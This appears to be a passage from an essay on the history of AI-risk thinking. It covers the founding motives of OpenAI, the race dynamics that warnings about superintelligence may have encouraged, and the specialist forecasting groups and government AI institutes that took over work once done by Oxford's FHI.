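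By December, months after giving FLI the $10 million, Musk was telling his partners to announce $1 billion for OpenAI and promising to cover whatever other donors didn't. He was afraid of Google's DeepMind and its head, Demis Hassabis. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes two of his co-founders as saying he worried that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship".

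Altman's argument has three steps: superintelligence is dangerous, somebody will build it anyway, and it would be safer if his own group built it first. Bostrom's book supports the first step. It also gives people a reason to care about who builds superintelligence first, because it argues that the first project to succeed might gain enough power to dominate the world. But starting another project doesn't necessarily make the world safer, because a second serious competitor gives the existing one a reason to hurry.

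Others who took the danger seriously saw this at the time. In January 2016 someone whose name is blacked out in the published emails told Musk that OpenAI's plan to share its technology openly might increase the risk. The email linked to Scott Alexander's essay *Should AI be open*, which the Future of Life Institute also published. Alexander objects that arguments about who will *use* a superintelligence rely on the assumption that someone could control it. Musk agreed with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, who replied that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the meantime.

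That exchange is a reason not to take all the founders' talk of safety at face value. They were competing with Google for a few dozen scientists and couldn't match its salaries, so a noble mission was also a way to recruit. The emails don't show how much each motive mattered.

Even without the warnings, there would probably have been a race. Google already owned DeepMind, and in 2017 its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Powerful AI would have attracted investors whatever Bostrom wrote. The warnings probably affected who joined the race and how early. They may also have made the companies more cautious, since their leaders at least knew the arguments. FHI and FLI can fairly say that they never asked anyone to found OpenAI. But people planning future warnings should expect some listeners to conclude that they should build the dangerous technology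 themselves.

### Specialists and government testers

FHI once ran surveys, analysed old predictions, studied AI safety and advised governments with a few dozen people. Separate organisations now do most of this work. AI Impacts surveys researchers, Epoch AI measures computing power and tests models, the Forecasting Research Institute tracks forecasters' accuracy, and the AI Futures Project builds models and scenarios.

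Forecasting benefits from this because much of the work is repetitive, and a philosopher who is free to choose a new topic every year is unlikely to keep repeating it. AI Impacts, for example, could track changes in researchers' opinions because it asked them nearly the same question from 2016 to 2023.

Governments have also set up their own institutes. Britain announced its AI Safety Institute around the summit it held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the United States soon followed. Their staff can test some models before release, which few outside researchers can do. But the institutes answer to politicians, who can change the institutes' purpose, just as Oxford's philosophy faculty could freeze FHI's hiring. In 2025 both governments dropped "safety" from their institutes' names, with Britain now referring to "security" and the United States to "standards and innovation".

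It is hard to tell how much officials use the specialists' forecasts. In the forum discussion *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, the Forecasting Research Institute said it had advised senior American national security officials and influenced AI companies' policies. It also said it couldn't share many details, so outsiders can't check whether a forecast ever changed a decision.

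The specialists are not fully independent of one another either. Grace worked with FHI before running AI Impacts, and Cotra moved from Open Philanthropy to METR. The AI Futures Project relied heavily on METR's findings when it revised its dates in November 2026, so a mistake by METR could make those dates wrong. Gould and Bostock relied on the AI Futures Project's model, so a mistake in that model would carry over to their figures.
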